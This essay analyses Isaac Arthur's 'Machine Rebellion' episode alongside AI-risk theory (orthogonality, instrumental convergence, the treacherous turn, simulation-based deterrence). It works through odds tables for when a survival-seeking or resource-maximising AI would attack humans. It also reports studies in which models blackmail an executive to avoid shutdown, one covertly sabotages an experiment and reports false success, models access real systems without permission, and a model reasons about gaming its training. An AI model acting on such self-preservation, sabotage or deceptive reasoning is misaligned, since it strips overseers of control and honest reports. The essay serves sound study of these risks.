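# Isaac Arthur's "Machine Rebellion" episode and its arguments about an AI uprising

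## The episode and the standard argument about dangerous AI

*Machine Rebellion*, released on November 30, 2017, is an episode of *Science & Futurism with Isaac Arthur*, a YouTube series about the long-term future of technology and civilization. Arthur, who has a degree in physics, releases an episode every Thursday, usually about half an hour long, in which he examines how an imagined future would work under known scientific laws. He takes many of his test cases from science fiction, and nearly all of them in this episode, because, as he says at the start, there had been no real machine rebellion to study.

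Arthur's stated aim is to work out which versions of the old fear of AI turning on humanity might be valid and which give no cause for alarm. He begins with the intelligent machine whose goal is to survive. His main example is Skynet, the defense computer in the *Terminator* films, and he argues that such a machine would have strong reasons not to attack. He then turns to machines built around a task or a rule, such as mining robots, robot servants and the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because that is its only goal. He is much less reassuring about these. In the closing minutes, he touches on machines that fight one another and on whether putting a thinking machine to work amounts to slavery.

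### Why fiction is full of revolts

Arthur gives two reasons why stories of AI uprisings are so common. One is that humans have a long history of rebellion. Rulers in probably every civilization have told people to obey or suffer, and sometimes the people rebel. Some revolts failed horribly, and some that succeeded replaced the old order with something about as bad. Arthur also describes a gentler kind of rebellion, which he calls arguably the most common, in which children grow up and stop obeying their parents. But few people like the thought of a successor to the whole species. Anyone who plans to build something as capable as a human therefore has what Arthur calls a "sort of justified concern" that it will turn on them.

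The other reason is that the premise takes little imagination. People know they would be tempted to make smart machines if they could, and technology seems to be on course to make that possible fairly soon.

This leaves writers with a plotting problem, because inventing an AI probably takes a large and fairly sane group of people, who would not set out to exterminate humanity. So the plot usually needs an accident. The makers don't realize the machine is sentient, or they know it is but miss its malevolence, or they notice the malevolence and think they can control it. Sometimes the makers themselves are malevolent, and this drives the machine mad, as in the *Doctor Who* story "Robot". Arthur finds most of this hard to believe, because AI researchers are the people most likely to know these stories and would be very unlikely to overlook a newly sentient machine.

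That is a fair objection to the scenario in which a machine wakes up unobserved. It is much weaker against the kind of accident that worries AI safety researchers, in which everyone is watching the machine but nobody knows how to set its goals.

### Why the title says "machine"

Arthur deliberately chose the word "machine" over "AI". He uses "machine rebellion" for any case of a machine acting against its makers' wishes, whether or not it has a mind. He explains the choice with the 2013 film *Elysium*, in which a sophisticated computer system with no mind of its own supervises a privileged society. The hero reprograms part of the system so that the downtrodden people of Earth count as citizens. Arthur imagines that someone with political or selfish motives had instead edited the definition to exclude a large part of humanity. The system would then expel or kill those people simply by following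 its program. It wouldn't have to be a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work.

The wide definition covers dangers that a film about an angry robot would leave out, but it also combines two different problems. In the inverted *Elysium*, the rebel is a person and the machine follows orders, so the remedy lies in security and politics. The standard argument about dangerous AI assumes no saboteur. The AI's makers may be careful and well-meaning, but the AI has a misaligned goal, meaning that it pursues a different aim from the one they intended.

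### The orthogonality thesis

Arthur's point about the human record applies a lesson about rulers and rebels to machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was wary of that kind of step. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he borrowed an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about old pulp magazine covers that show a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists had given a creature with a wholly different evolutionary history the desires of a human man. An AI could be stranger still, because one might expect an evolved alien to care about food, injury or offspring, while an artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake.

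According to Bostrom's more general orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, not wisdom. There are small exceptions. A very unintelligent system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

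Bostrom gives several replies to the objection that a truly intelligent machine would notice that counting grains of sand is pointless and find something better to do. If David Hume was right that beliefs move nobody to act without some desire, learning more facts will not by itself change a machine's goals. Even if Hume was wrong, a strong enough standing desire could override whatever the machine came to believe. And even if there are moral truths that would move any fully rational being, a system could be superb at planning and lack the faculty needed to grasp them. Bostrom cites Derek Parfit's imaginary hedonist, who cares about future pain in the ordinary way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

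Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about AI for two decades, restated the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Orthogonality*, a page in the book's online supplement, explains the thesis with a more everyday example. Someone who must sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family does not give up because cubes are boring. Another mind could make the same calculations about how to produce cubes, but act on them directly rather than to feed a family. Such an AI could pass a written ethics exam without its answers affecting what it did.

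The thesis is about which minds are possible. Bostrom and the supplement both note that it leaves open which goals are easy or hard to build into a real system, so it alone doesn't support predictions about any actual AI. It does imply that intelligence doesn't guarantee decency. Arthur assumes something close to that guarantee when he expects a self-taught machine to find ethics and poetry as fascinating as people do. It may well find them fascinating and still not be bound by ethics. Later in the episode, Arthur describes a mining robot whose core motivation is "flat out perpendicular to ours". Bostrom uses a similar geometric metaphor, but he means that goals and intelligence vary independently, while Arthur means that the robot's goals point away from human goals.

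### Instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had already argued that some of an AI's behavior would be predictable even if it could want nearly anything. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008, he claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies. His best-known example is a chess-playing robot. In a short talk on the paper that March, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said that such a robot, unless its designers were very careful, would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources.

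The argument assumes only that a system picks whichever action best serves its goal, so the system doesn't need to fear death. Economists describe such a goal with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. The system chooses the action with the highest average score, weighting each outcome by its probability. Suppose the robot expects to win a thousand more games if it keeps running and none if someone pulls the plug. An action that lowers the chance of unplugging by one percentage point is then worth ten games. The robot does better by taking that action if it loses fewer than ten games by doing so, but it leaves the plug alone if resisting would lose it too many.

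Omohundro argued that we should expect an AI to have consistent preferences of this sort because inconsistent ones waste resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, paying for each leg and never ending up better off by its own standards. A system able to rewrite itself would have reason to remove such flaws. It would also have reason to protect its utility function from editing, because a future version with a different goal would do little to advance its current goal.

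Omohundro later condensed the point about self-protection in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). He wrote that his nine-year-old nephew could follow it, but that adults at some of his lectures had stood up, red in the face, to object.

Bostrom gave the name "instrumental convergence" to the general claim that AIs with very different final goals would have the same intermediate aims, because the same few things help with almost any project. He listed five of these aims: survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Even an AI with a modest goal might pursue them. If told to make just 32 paperclips, it could go on gathering resources to keep checking that it had made 32, as long as it had no better use for its time.

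Bostrom argues that an AI may place no value on its own existence and still have reason to survive, because it can usually do more for its goal if it exists. Software that can copy itself may not value any particular copy. Bostrom also dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge like the ones people feel. Most people file tax returns, which helps them with nearly everything else they want from life, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

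Omohundro defined his drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and much of his argument depends on that qualification. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Bostrom's Oxford institute, raised this weakness in an interview, Lempel, Wiblin and Harris's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020). Garfinkel observed that most possible ways of building an airplane leave at least one window open, yet airplanes fly with their windows shut. We can conclude little from the fact that most possible goals would make an AI dangerous until we know how engineers choose among them.

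Soares answers that engineers don't directly choose what an AI wants. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, a 2025 episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, he described modern AIs as "grown rather than crafted". Developers write the procedure that shapes a system out of data and computing power, but they don't write the resulting system. He compared this to evolution, which gave humans a taste for sugar and fat that kept them healthy until they could invent junk food. Training may likewise produce an AI with a goal that overlaps with helpfulness only while the AI is weak.

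Soares admitted that an AI with good goals and an AI with such a substitute would both look helpful today, so everyday helpfulness doesn't show which one we have. He put more weight on odd cases, such as chatbots that feed a user's delusions even though they can say, when asked, that they shouldn't. These cases are some evidence that training doesn't produce what developers intend, but they fall far short of showing that a much stronger system would kill anyone. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu complained, in an essay excerpted in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, that the book's arguments "aren't rooted in evidence". That criticism is reasonable when applied to the step from today's odd behavior to extinction.

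### The treacherous turn

The remaining step explains why an AI's good behavior might not be reassuring. It comes from a passage in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* that also circulates as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. Bostrom imagines years in which smarter cars crash less and smarter drones kill fewer bystanders, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a very advanced system in a closed environment, see it cooperate well, and let it out.

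They are wrong to think the test revealed the system's goals. An AI with good goals would cooperate, but so would one with a misaligned goal if it expected to lose a fight. Bostrom called the result a treacherous turn, in which the AI behaves well while it is weak, then turns on its makers "without warning or provocation" once it is strong enough to win.

It does not require a long-term plan, or even a wish to survive. An AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy might sincerely try to be useful and charming until it becomes intelligent enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Another AI might accept its own destruction, and first malfunction in a way that reassures the engineers, if that led them to trust a successor with similar goals.

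Garfinkel doubted that the turn would come as such a surprise. If AI improves gradually and spreads through the economy, people should encounter clumsy, low-stakes deception well before the disastrous kind. MIRI's 2025 position statement, *The Problem*, accepts that early attempts will be clumsy but warns that observers may dismiss them for that reason. Both sides expect warning signs but differ over whether people will act on them.

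### An argument without a grievance

The standard argument assumes a capable system, a goal slightly or wildly different from the intended one, and a world in which people and the system have uses for the same things. The system does not have to be angry, whereas machines in fiction usually revolt because they have been wronged or have come to see humans as the enemy. MIRI gives the example of an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. Such a system would treat a person in the way as an obstacle, just as it would a wall, and would treat an attempt to shut it down or change its goal the same way. Soares expects people to die "as a side effect", because a system that did not care about them would put the world's resources to other uses.

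Even the word "want" means less here than it does in a film. *Resources for Chapter 3*, another page of the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, explains that an AI wants something if it reliably steers toward it, adapting to obstacles, whether or not it has feelings. The chess program Stockfish already does this when it plays, without mercy or malice toward its opponent.

Similarly, the standard argument does not depend on an AI wanting freedom for its own sake, as a human rebel may. The AI values freedom only as far as it serves its goal. Better treatment might well satisfy a machine with a real grievance, but it would not remove the motive of one that wants titanium cubes.

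Arthur places Skynet somewhere between the rebel and the cube maker. It has no ideology and represents no oppressed class, and it wants above all to live. Bostrom would normally treat survival as only a means, but a machine that valued it as an end would face much the same choice about when to fight, and his theory is least settled on that choice. He conceded that an AI unsure whether other powerful minds exist faces strategic questions "that we do not currently fully comprehend". He added in a footnote that a superintelligence might think it quite likely that it lives in a computer simulation, and might act accordingly. Much of Arthur's case for a peaceful Skynet depends on those two uncertainties.

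## Skynet and the machine that wants to survive

In the first two *Terminator* films, Skynet learns quickly and soon becomes conscious. Its operators notice that something is wrong and try to switch it off, so it fires American missiles at the Soviet Union, which fires back. Arthur thinks the first film is good and doesn't hold the setup against it. But he argues in *Machine rebellion* that hardly any step of this plot would work, and that a machine clever enough to threaten humanity would see why.

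### How the makers would have to fail

Arthur starts with the idea that a machine could become conscious by accident and researchers could overlook it. He compares this to Bigfoot walking around a cryptozoology convention, shaking hands, without anyone noticing. He grants that the people there might take Bigfoot for someone in a costume. Researchers might likewise dismiss a real mind because they suspected they were only seeing what they wanted to see, but he still finds the scenario far-fetched.

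Since Arthur's episode, an AI developer has overlooked an incident, though a smaller one than the emergence of a new mind. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' real computer systems without permission during security tests. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found the transcripts only in August because an automated search of about 141,000 others had missed them. It then widened the search to 481 million. Arthur pictures attentive experts around one machine, but a company that runs AI on this scale can miss what happened in a single session even if its staff are competent.

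Arthur next objects that a missile takes far longer to reach another continent than a person takes to switch off a computer. He allows one second for the switch, or a minute if two people must turn separate keys. Even a government that trusted the machine completely would want an off switch in case of a virus. He complains that most stories of this kind need a whole group of people to skip a long list of obvious safeguards, any one of which would have prevented the uprising.

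The switch would kill Skynet before its first missile landed, making the attack pointless for Skynet, but it wouldn't call the missiles back. The switch protects people only if it deters the attack. Arthur's case therefore depends on the machine knowing or suspecting that the switch exists, and caring enough about surviving to be deterred.

### What the machine cannot know

If the security around a newly aware AI looks terrible, its makers may be reckless and stupid, or they may want it to think so. Arthur expects a cautious machine to wonder whether it is the one being stupid, and whether a second, smarter layer of security will appear as soon as it acts. Its plan could also fail if people respond in ways it didn't consider, just as a chess player who announces checkmate in four moves may not expect the loser to attack with the game clock.

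The machine can also read about its makers, which should worry it further. They outnumber it seven billion to one and have committed genocide several times. They also talk about fates worse than death and have sometimes created them, so a failed attack could lead to something worse than deletion.

Arthur relies most on his next argument, that the machine has reason to suspect its world is fake. Its existence proves that its makers can create intelligent machines, which could help them fake a world. They built all its senses and know exactly what goes into each. They are also nervous about AI, so they have an obvious motive to put a new one in a false situation and see what it does. The machine would therefore find control of a nuclear arsenal suspiciously convenient.

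Arthur gives the machine three main options. It can attack and risk a fatal failure. It can hide its awareness while it learns more, although its makers become more likely to notice as time passes. Or it can try to persuade them to let it live, perhaps even go free. He adds exile and cooperation as further options. He thinks it short-sighted for a machine that wants to survive to start a fight that can end only in its own death or everyone else's, when it is effectively immortal and can take its time.

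Playing possum is much less reassuring than the other peaceful options, because a treacherous turn begins the same way. Skynet also had no time to wait, since its operators were already trying to switch it off.

### The threat from any living human

Arthur addresses the common rebuttal that humans pose some threat to the machine as long as they exist, whether the odds are one in a million or close to certain. On this view, the machine should kill them all if it can do so at no more risk than letting them live.

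He replies that the machine has to think about more than its opponent. A chess player who hits the other player with the clock brings in people who weren't part of the game, and in the machine's case these may be aliens. It would know about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why such an old and large universe shows no sign of other intelligent life. Perhaps nobody is there, but anyone who is could probably crush the machine and has so far chosen not to. Wiping out its makers could well change their minds. A species might plead that its ancestors did the killing, but an immortal machine would have done it itself.

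Even small doubts like these can change the machine's decision. Suppose an attack gives it a 95% chance of survival and coexistence gives it 90%. If it cares only about surviving, it attacks. But if there is also a 10% chance that the situation is a test in which the makers delete any machine that attacks, attacking gives it only a 90% of 95%, or 85.5%, chance of survival. Coexistence still gives it 90%, assuming that waiting is equally safe in a test, so it waits. Any suspicion above about 5.3% would have been enough. The possibility of alien avengers would also lower its chance of surviving an attack, because it could win the war and still be destroyed.

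| Chance of winning if the world is real | Chance that it is a test | Survival if it attacks | Survival if it waits | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 95% | 90% | Attack |
| 95% | 10% | 85.5% | 90% | Wait |
| 99.9% | 10% | 89.9% | 90% | Wait, just |
| 99.9% | 1% | 98.9% | 90% | Attack |

This supports Arthur's argument more than one might expect. Even if the machine sees only a 10% chance that it is being tested, no amount of extra strength makes an attack worthwhile unless it also becomes more confident that its world is real. Arthur suggests that it might never become so, since a test of its ethics could continue until it voluntarily gave up the power to kill everyone.

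But the 90% for coexistence may not last. Arthur treats immortality as a reason for patience, yet a long life also gives humans more chances to destroy the machine. If they had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year, it would have a 90% chance of lasting about 105 years and only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand. Attacking offers better odds than 37%, even with the 10% suspicion. The machine could use the time to make itself safer, but much of what made it safer would also make it more likely to win a war. Arthur's argument therefore gives it a good reason to delay an attack but doesn't remove its motive for one.

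### Supplies and trust

While arguing that the quiet sky should make the machine hesitate, Arthur also concedes a premise of the standard argument. He says the machine's most obvious path to survival is to take every resource it can reach, because "there's no such thing as too many supplies". This is instrumental convergence, though he doesn't name it, and it gives the machine a reason to push humans aside even if it isn't afraid of them.

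Arthur's reading of the night sky slightly weakens this concern. If no one else is visibly taking every resource they can reach, a cautious machine might hesitate to be the first. But it could do great harm on one planet before the effects were visible from a distance.

Arthur also considers a machine that has won people's complete trust and might be planning to betray them. They wouldn't suspect it until it attacked. Arthur argues that it would have little reason to attack, because people so fully under its influence would pose no realistic threat. It would also be taking a risk, since its world might be a simulation and its real makers might deactivate it for killing them.

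Arthur's argument can hold even if the machine cares only about survival. If trust raises its chance of surviving through coexistence to 99%, then an attack with a 99.9% chance of success and a 1% chance of being a test is slightly worse, at about 98.9%. The machine therefore leaves its friends alone, though the difference is only a tenth of a percentage point.

Arthur's premises still give the machine a reason to betray people who trust it. It knows that its makers can build something as intelligent as itself, because they already have. Even people who trust it completely may build a rival out of curiosity or for profit, and that rival could be far more dangerous to it than they are. At the least, it would want control over what they build. A machine that can never have too many supplies would also gain by taking whatever its friends were using, and their trust would make that easier. The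 reply works for a machine that fears only people who might switch it off, but the machine Arthur has already described has other motives too.

### Judges outside the world

Bostrom considered the restraining effect of a possible simulation before Arthur did, calling it anthropic capture in *Superintelligence*. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines this as a control method in which an AI thinks it might be in a simulation and so tries to behave in ways its simulators will reward. It is one of the methods that limit an AI's behavior without changing its goals. Arthur's Skynet fits the description well, since it spares people because simulators may be watching.

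*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft by Bostrom (2024), contains the same idea on a much larger scale. The "cosmic host" is whatever entity or group of entities has the dominant influence over the cosmos as a whole. It might consist of simulators, galactic civilizations, superintelligences or a god. Bostrom thinks one probably exists, partly because we may be living in a simulation and partly because an infinite universe would contain very advanced civilizations. He argues that if the host has norms, we have both prudential and moral reasons to respect them. A superintelligence would be better than we are at working out what those norms are, and we could expect it to follow them as far as doing so was in its interest.

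So far this supports Arthur, but some of the details weaken his case. Bostrom considers it far from certain, and arguably not even likely, that the observable universe contains other civilizations, so the prospect of an alien fleet arriving a few months after the crime is a weak deterrent. He also notes that simulators may be unable to intervene if the purpose of their simulation requires them to leave it alone. And some prudential reasons for good conduct may depend on "particular kinds of uncertainty" that a better-informed civilization would no longer have. Bostrom makes this point about humanity's descendants, but it applies equally to a machine whose suspicion falls from 10% to 1%.

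Arthur assumes that the judges would be appalled by genocide. Bostrom warns against mistaking human norms for cosmic ones, and raises the possibility that the host consists mostly of AIs that escaped their own makers' intentions. If such AIs tend to end up with the same goal, he writes, the host may well prefer that the next one escape too. In that case, a machine that wanted to please the host would have a reason to rebel.

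How well the threat of punishment works also depends on how much the AI values additional resources. Bostrom observes that humans would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. An AI that valued each additional galaxy as much as the first would be indifferent between the two, and would take the gamble if the odds were slightly better. Fear of a hidden judge should therefore work best on an AI that needs little and worst on one that always values having more, which is the kind people worry about most.

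*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a reply to Bostrom, asks whether the idea of a cosmic host is mostly unfalsifiable and finds that its assumptions about the motives of aliens and superintelligences need better support. Arthur's assumptions about the motives of aliens do too. His simulated test has better support, because developers do put AI systems in false situations to see how they behave.

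### The blackmail experiments

Near the end of the episode, Arthur says that instead of using nuclear weapons, an AI that wanted its freedom could hack the people overseeing it and blackmail them, or bribe them with dirt on their enemies. *Agentic misalignment*, a study Anthropic published seven and a half years later, in June 2025, gave 16 leading language models from several developers the opportunity to use blackmail.

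Each model played Alex, an AI agent that monitored email at a fictional company and could send messages without approval. In the main version, the researchers told Alex to serve American interests. It then read emails showing that the company was changing direction, that an executive named Kyle would wipe it at the end of the day, and that a system with different goals would replace it. Other emails showed that Kyle was having an affair. The researchers had also ruled out milder ways to prevent the wipe. Colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, the board could not be reached, and any successor to Kyle would do the same.

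Over 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. GPT-4o did so in 15% of runs, and Llama 4 Maverick in none until the researchers changed the prompt slightly. In an earlier demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 had seven minutes left and listed five choices, including accepting the shutdown and asking Kyle to talk. It rejected talking as too slow and unlikely to work, and sent a veiled threat.

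Arthur was right about the method, but the motive is harder to identify. When the researchers removed the conflict of goals and left only the threat of replacement, Claude Opus 4 still used blackmail in 86% of runs, but GPT-4.1 fell from 80% to zero. With neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. When Anthropic guaranteed that the models would keep running but gave them a goal at odds with the company's, all 16 leaked secret documents to a supposed competitor at least some of the time. That isn't Skynet's motive, and is closer to the one in the standard argument, in which survival matters only as a means.

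The setup was also contrived. The researchers acknowledged that they may have nudged the models toward using the affair by forcing a choice between failure and harm and by mentioning the affair right next to the shutdown. They knew of no such case in real use.

One version of the experiment comes close to Arthur's simulation argument. The researchers told Claude Opus 4 that it was either in an evaluation or in real use, and asked it to consider which before acting. In 500 runs, it stated that it was in an evaluation 64.8% of the time and blackmailed Kyle in 6.5% of those cases. It stated that the situation was real 21.4% of the time and blackmailed him in 55.1% of those cases.

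An eightfold difference is what Arthur would predict if evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, restrains the model. This isn't proof, because the model sorted the runs itself, and whatever led it to call a scene fake may also have led it to behave. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always reflect what produced its actions. The default result fits Arthur less well, because his machine is suspicious from the start, while Claude Opus 4 seems to have considered the possibility of a test only when asked. Anthropic found rates as high as those in ordinary runs only where the model had decided the scene was real, which suggests that it didn't normally consider that it might be in a test.

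### What later models do

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, reported that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on the test, meaning that it never resorted to blackmail. The training methods matter for Arthur's argument because none of them relied on making the model afraid of its makers. Training a model on examples of good behavior in very similar traps cut its rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting those examples so that the model also weighed its values brought the rate down to 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people facing ethical dilemmas of their own, worked equally well.

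Anthropic traced the blackmail to "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving", according to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*. If so, the models may have been imitating characters like Skynet rather than concluding on their own that they had to commit a crime to survive. In one experiment, documents about Claude's intended character, combined with fiction about AIs that behave admirably, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

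A perfect score on a famous test is still limited evidence of how an AI will behave elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduced its misbehavior on one to almost zero by training on similar traps, yet misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Relying on Arthur's argument also conflicts with testing an AI's character, because a test works only if the AI doesn't recognize it, while the fear of tests restrains an AI only if it suspects them everywhere. As developers make their tests more convincing, an AI has less reason to doubt that an apparent opportunity is real.

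Suspicion doesn't always restrain a model. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to work on a fictional research project. The model had objected to an experiment that would remove some of its capacity to report on itself, but the project's leader had overruled it. In one run, it reasoned that if it canceled the job, the team would notice and restart it. It instead secretly swapped in a file of zeros that made the experiment do nothing, reported success, and admitted what it had done only when questioned directly. It covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. It said it suspected a test in 12 runs and sabotaged 7 of those, compared with 4 of the other 8. The sample is small, but it shows no sign of the caution Arthur expects.

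A model may also misjudge what a test rewards. OpenAI describes how a model could correctly recognize a test but wrongly conclude that always obeying will earn a good score, when the test is meant to check whether it refuses dangerous instructions. In the four security incidents, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet, and the systems it broke into were real. Arthur's machine behaves well because it fears that a real-looking world may be fake, but telling Claude that its world was fake did not protect real people.

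### Behaving well to avoid being changed

Arthur's simulated machine worries about deletion, whereas developers alter a language model in training based on how it behaves. In October, Højmark and Newman (2026), of the safety organization Apollo Research, reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape future models. They noticed this while reading transcripts from routine tests. Nobody had prompted the model to reason this way, and the test scenarios did not mention training. It sometimes reasoned, for instance, that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later.

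In a longer version, Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit came from reward seeking, a trained model's tendency to aim at whatever its grader will score well, combined with elaborate reasoning about the tests themselves. In the cases they found, GLM-5.3 seemed to think its developers wanted the goals it was protecting, which makes it a poor example of a rebel. But a model with a misaligned goal could use the same reasoning just as well. It could behave perfectly throughout training so that its developers had no reason to change it, then pursue its own goal once training was over.

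Such a model would behave well to keep its goal from being changed, and it would lose that reason once the developers stopped making changes. Tests of the finished model could come too late to detect this reasoning. Højmark and Newman therefore want researchers to search transcripts from throughout training, and they urge any developer that finds such reasoning to disclose it publicly.

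## Paperclip makers, mining robots and servants with the wrong goal

Arthur argues in *Machine Rebellion* that a revolt could begin with machines less intelligent than people, perhaps more easily than with smarter ones. He imagines mining robots whose main motivation is to find and extract a particular ore. Such a robot has no interest in freedom and no quarrel with humanity, but it might still demand a better site or defect to a company with richer deposits. It might get tired of titanium and want aluminum. Or it might notice that humans value gold more, decide that it ought to be mining gold, and kill the gold-mining robots along with any human who tries to stop it.

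Only some of this follows from the robot's goal. Defecting does, because a robot that wants ore will get more of it where the deposits are richer. A bored human miner might tire of titanium, but by Omohundro's reasoning a machine that wanted titanium would resist any change that made it want something else. The robot that kills for gold is harder to explain. Perhaps its makers wanted it to dig up whatever was valuable, and it learned from them what was valuable but not what they would refuse to do to get it.

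### When victory is worth a hundred times more

The paperclip maximizer has the same single-mindedness and far more ability. In Arthur's version, a factory AI makes paperclips and learns better ways to make them. Eventually it turns the galaxy, including people, into paperclips and the machines that produce them. It does this to people because it can use their atoms, not because it hates them. Its only reason to survive is to make more paperclips, and Arthur thinks it might let humans live if they agreed to make paperclips too.

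Alignment Forum's *Paperclip Maximizer* says the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a machine and paperclips stir no strong feelings, whereas an audience might half sympathize with an AI that would do anything to cure cancer. Arthur distinguishes the machine from the Borg in *Star Trek* and the Replicators in *Stargate*, which it resembles only on the surface. They too convert everything they meet, but they absorb and reproduce much as living things do.

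Arthur's reasons for a peaceful Skynet mostly fail for this machine. Suppose that it is sure to get 1 unit of what it wants by living alongside people, and that it would get 100 units by defeating them and nothing if its attack failed. If it values every unit equally, an attack with a probability *p* of success is worth 100*p*, which is more than 1 whenever *p* is above 1%. Skynet's goal is to survive, and surviving a war is worth no more to it than surviving in peace. If it has a 90% chance of surviving in peace, war is the better choice only if its chance of surviving one is above 90%.

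Fear of a hidden test also deters a paperclip maximizer much less than it deterred Skynet. A 10% suspicion of a test was enough to keep Skynet peaceful, however strong it became. A paperclip maximizer that sees a 50% chance of a test, in which attacking would gain it nothing, still attacks if it has more than a 2% chance of winning in the real world. A maximizer sure of winning there would hold back only if it were more than 99% sure that it was in a test.

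Diminishing returns change this a good deal. People value a second house less than their first, and a machine might value its second unit less than its first. The table shows the chance of winning above which an attack is worthwhile, using the same 1 and 100 units.

| How the machine values what it gets | Attack pays above | Attack pays above, if it sees a 50% chance of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit counts equally | 1% | 2% |
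| Value grows with the square root of the amount | 10% | 20% |
| Value grows with the logarithm of one plus the amount | 15% | 30% |
| One unit is enough | Never | Never |

A ratio of 100 is also low for a machine that could gain a galaxy. If victory brought a million units, a machine that valued them all equally would attack with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. The square-root machine would need a chance of one in a thousand, and the logarithmic one would still need about 5%.

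A machine that needs only one unit to meet its goal has nothing to gain from war if peace is certain to provide that unit. If peace provides it only 90% of the time, the machine faces the same choice as Skynet and should attack if its chance of success is better than 90%. So a modest goal makes a machine safe only if it can reach that goal peacefully and be certain of it. Bostrom's machine that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips is never certain. Also, developers who can't directly write a system's goals can't write diminishing returns into them.

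### Servants and definitions

Arthur next considers machines that rebel by doing their jobs. A robot built to serve, protect and obey people might force them to accept its service. Isaac Asimov later added a Zeroth Law to his robot stories, which puts humanity ahead of any individual human. Arthur observes that without clear definitions of "humanity" and "human", the robots might keep everyone in pods, enjoying pleasant simulations, to gain total control over each person's safety. He suggests an alternative plot for *The Matrix* in which Morpheus has never met a real person, since a real person might hurt him. Asimov merged his *Robots* and *Foundation* series by having robots steer humanity into a hive mind that naturally follows the laws of robotics.

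In Asimov's story "That Thou Art Mindful of Him", the original laws require robots to obey all humans and protect them all equally. This works on an asteroid with a few technicians but not on a crowded Earth, so the manufacturer lets new robots judge who has legitimate authority and whom to protect first. The robots eventually conclude that they count as human themselves, that they are the most legitimate authority, and that they must protect their own existence whatever happens. They reach these conclusions by using the discretion their makers gave them, without any tampering, and greater intelligence would only have made them better at defending their reasoning.

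Arthur finds a cruder version in the television series *Babylon 5*, where a people tired of invasions programs a living weapon to kill aliens. Its definition of an alien is so bad that it exterminates its makers as well. He expects similar trouble from an AI that defines humans by their DNA. It might kill anyone with mutations outside a fixed range, or attack cyborgs and other AIs. It might even kill pets, because any animal poses some risk to people. The same reasoning was supposed to make Skynet kill every last human, though this AI's goal is to protect them.

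In the inverted *Elysium*, a person edits the definition of a citizen, so the scenario doesn't require the machine to reason. Arthur adds that such a system could also pick up a harmful change by accident. He says a machine rebellion could equally favor the oppressed, since someone might program robots to value freedom and they might then join human rebels. He notes that fictional AIs horrified by human cruelty sometimes turn genocidal but rarely target the cruel people themselves, for instance by releasing their secrets.

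Machines with strange goals may also have no reason to cooperate with one another. Arthur imagines a paperclip maximizer at war with the Greenfly, the machines in Alastair Reynolds's *Revelation Space* novels, which turn everything into habitats for life. Such a war could put people in great danger even if neither side had any interest in them.

### Three ways of making a mind

Arthur thinks biology makes behavior fairly predictable, even when it looks mad. A male spider dances for a mate that then eats him, but we can see what the dance is for. An AI could be stranger than any alien, because aliens presumably evolved. He lists three ways to make an AI: let it learn everything for itself, program it completely, or copy a human mind. He expects real AIs to mix these methods, like colors made from red, green and blue. One might be a copied mind with some programmed changes, and another might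 be a mostly programmed machine with some freedom to learn.

He considers pure self-learning the most dangerous, because a machine with very little programming could develop "crazy behavior that's not actually crazy". There is good evidence for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which describes two systems that looked competent until circumstances changed. A game-playing AI earned its reward by collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. A program that seemed to diagnose pneumonia from X-rays had learned to recognize which hospital took them.

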